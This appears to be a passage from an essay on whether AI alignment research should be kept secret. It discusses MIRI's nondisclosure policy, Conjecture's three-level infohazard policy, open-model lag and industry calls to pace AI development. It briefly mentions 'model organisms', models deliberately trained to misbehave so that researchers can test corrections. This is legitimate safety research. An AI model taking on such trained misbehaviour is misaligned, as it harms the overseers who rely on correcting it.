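Nielsen's argument implies that the laboratory should ask what its method will make profitable and help to build defences outside the AI companies before releasing it. The argument does not directly support secrecy. His evidence that alignment work has sped up AI comes largely from RLHF and ChatGPT, so anyone who shares Christiano's view of that episode has less reason to accept that claim.

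### MIRI closes its doors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied AI alignment since long before ChatGPT, announced in its *2018 update* that it would keep most of its results internal. It would release a result only if it specifically decided to, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make the alignment problem easier to state and solve. It could not predict whether those concepts would also help people build more powerful AI, and used two examples from mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and a discovery like that would be worth sharing widely. Probability theory was central to the development of programs that recognise pictures of cats,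 although it cannot recognise them by itself. Publishing an alignment discovery that was more like probability theory might do harm years later.

MIRI also intended secrecy to help its researchers think. Some of them avoided promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These are only the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that people who must publish everything may avoid the ideas most likely to lead to a solution. The models of races leave out this drawback of openness.

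MIRI thought it lost little by not sharing its half-formed ideas, since few outsiders could use them and explaining them took time. It admitted that this policy had a real drawback, which was that it would make it harder to work with others on the same problems.

Its concern about advancing AI capabilities was also weaker if AGI was close, because a new theory would have little time to influence ordinary AI research. This should not reassure the laboratory much. Its rivals' systems lack only the method, so the rivals would not need years to turn a theory into a product.

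MIRI's leaders later came to feel that their alignment research had failed. In *The Problem*, MIRI called on governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and its research leaders estimated that if there is no aggressive response, the chance of human extinction is more than 90%.

It is hard to tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure. MIRI had published its earlier work, which had not solved the problem either. But critics complained that outsiders could not check the secret research. One discussion questioned paying people to study ideas they consider too dangerous to share. Donors can't easily distinguish a dangerous discovery from no discovery, and a dishonest researcher could exploit this. Secrecy also keeps other researchers from learning from mistakes.

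MIRI's policy was not much of a test of secrecy, because its research failed to produce a powerful method it would have needed to keep from rivals.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an alignment company, worried about more ordinary secrets, such as code that trains a model faster. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How a project becomes more open |
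|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project and a coordinator must agree |
| **Private** | Particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture | Every member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| **Public** | Everyone | Already fully open |

The lists were short because every extra person makes a leak more likely. Conjecture calculated that if each of thirty employees was 95% likely to keep every secret, there was a 21% chance that all of them would. It therefore preferred to keep whole projects separate, asked staff to share secrets in conversation rather than in writing, and made intentional leaks grounds for immediate dismissal, even for its leaders.

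The list of hazards included an attention hazard. Employees were not to reveal that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for training models faster, since this might draw other developers to it. The company did not want staff to lie, so if somebody asked directly, they were to say that a policy prevented them from answering, and why. But a rival who hears that answer learns that there may be something to find. American physicists gave Soviet scientists a similar clue when their papers disappeared from the journals.

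The rules for publication guard against the unilateralist's curse, but they also let one mistaken member block the release of something useful. Conjecture seems to have accepted this drawback deliberately. It wanted any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable to be secret, and its coordinator needed a good reason to refuse a request for secrecy.

The policy has two limits that matter to the laboratory. Conjecture designed it to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies, who would probably be interested in a method for controlling superhuman AI. It also covers information that makes AI more capable, and gives little help with a technique whose main purpose is safety. One reader pointed out that the policy explains how to protect a hazardous idea but largely leaves the coordinator and project leaders to decide which ideas are hazardous.

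Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account, and it hoped that organisations with similar rules would trust one another more easily. It is hard to tell whether the rules prevented any harm. A leak would have been visible, but nobody outside could know what a rival would have done with a secret that was kept.

### What companies publish now

The leading AI companies publish a good deal of alignment research but often withhold the details that make their models more capable. Transformer describes published work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test ways of correcting them. Anthropic has published a constitution that sets out the principles it wants Claude to follow, and in August 2026 it published a paper on automated alignment researchers.

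The people who argued about RLHF in 2023 had to guess how OpenAI and Microsoft had trained their chatbots. Nielsen complained in 2025 that companies either test their own models or give outside testers only limited access. A reader of a company's safety research may therefore learn how a technique works but not how well it works on the company's best model.

This division resembles the advice to leave the tests on the laboratory's largest system out of its paper. But it depends on separating safety from capability, and RLHF shows how difficult that can be. A company could have honestly described the 2017 method as safety research and still given competitors part of a very successful product.

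Commercial secrets may not last long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. If the laboratory's method spread that fast, a plan to keep it secret for three years would be unrealistic.

The comparison is rough because Epoch's figure measures what models can do, and a rival can often match a result without knowing how the leader achieved it. A model's answers may also help competitors train their own models while revealing little about a control method. RLHF took far longer to spread into successful products, even though its inventors had published it. But if AI systems become good at alignment research, several laboratories could use them on the same problem and find similar solutions at about the same time.

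### Close rivals who ask for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the researchers behind the 2017 RLHF paper, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It followed a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate worldwide.

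The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

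These leaders can compare their models on public tests, so they know roughly how close their rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge would make them cut corners. The leaders' statements better fit *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms that can see each other's progress may agree to hold back. The statements are also what one would expect in a coordination problem. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone, but it needed its competitors' agreement to slow down.

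Public statements are weak evidence of what companies will do. The leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and established companies may welcome rules that keep out new ones. The White House accord that six companies later signed doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Reports from outside evaluators would be more useful, because they could show whether a company that asks for restraint is slowing its own work.
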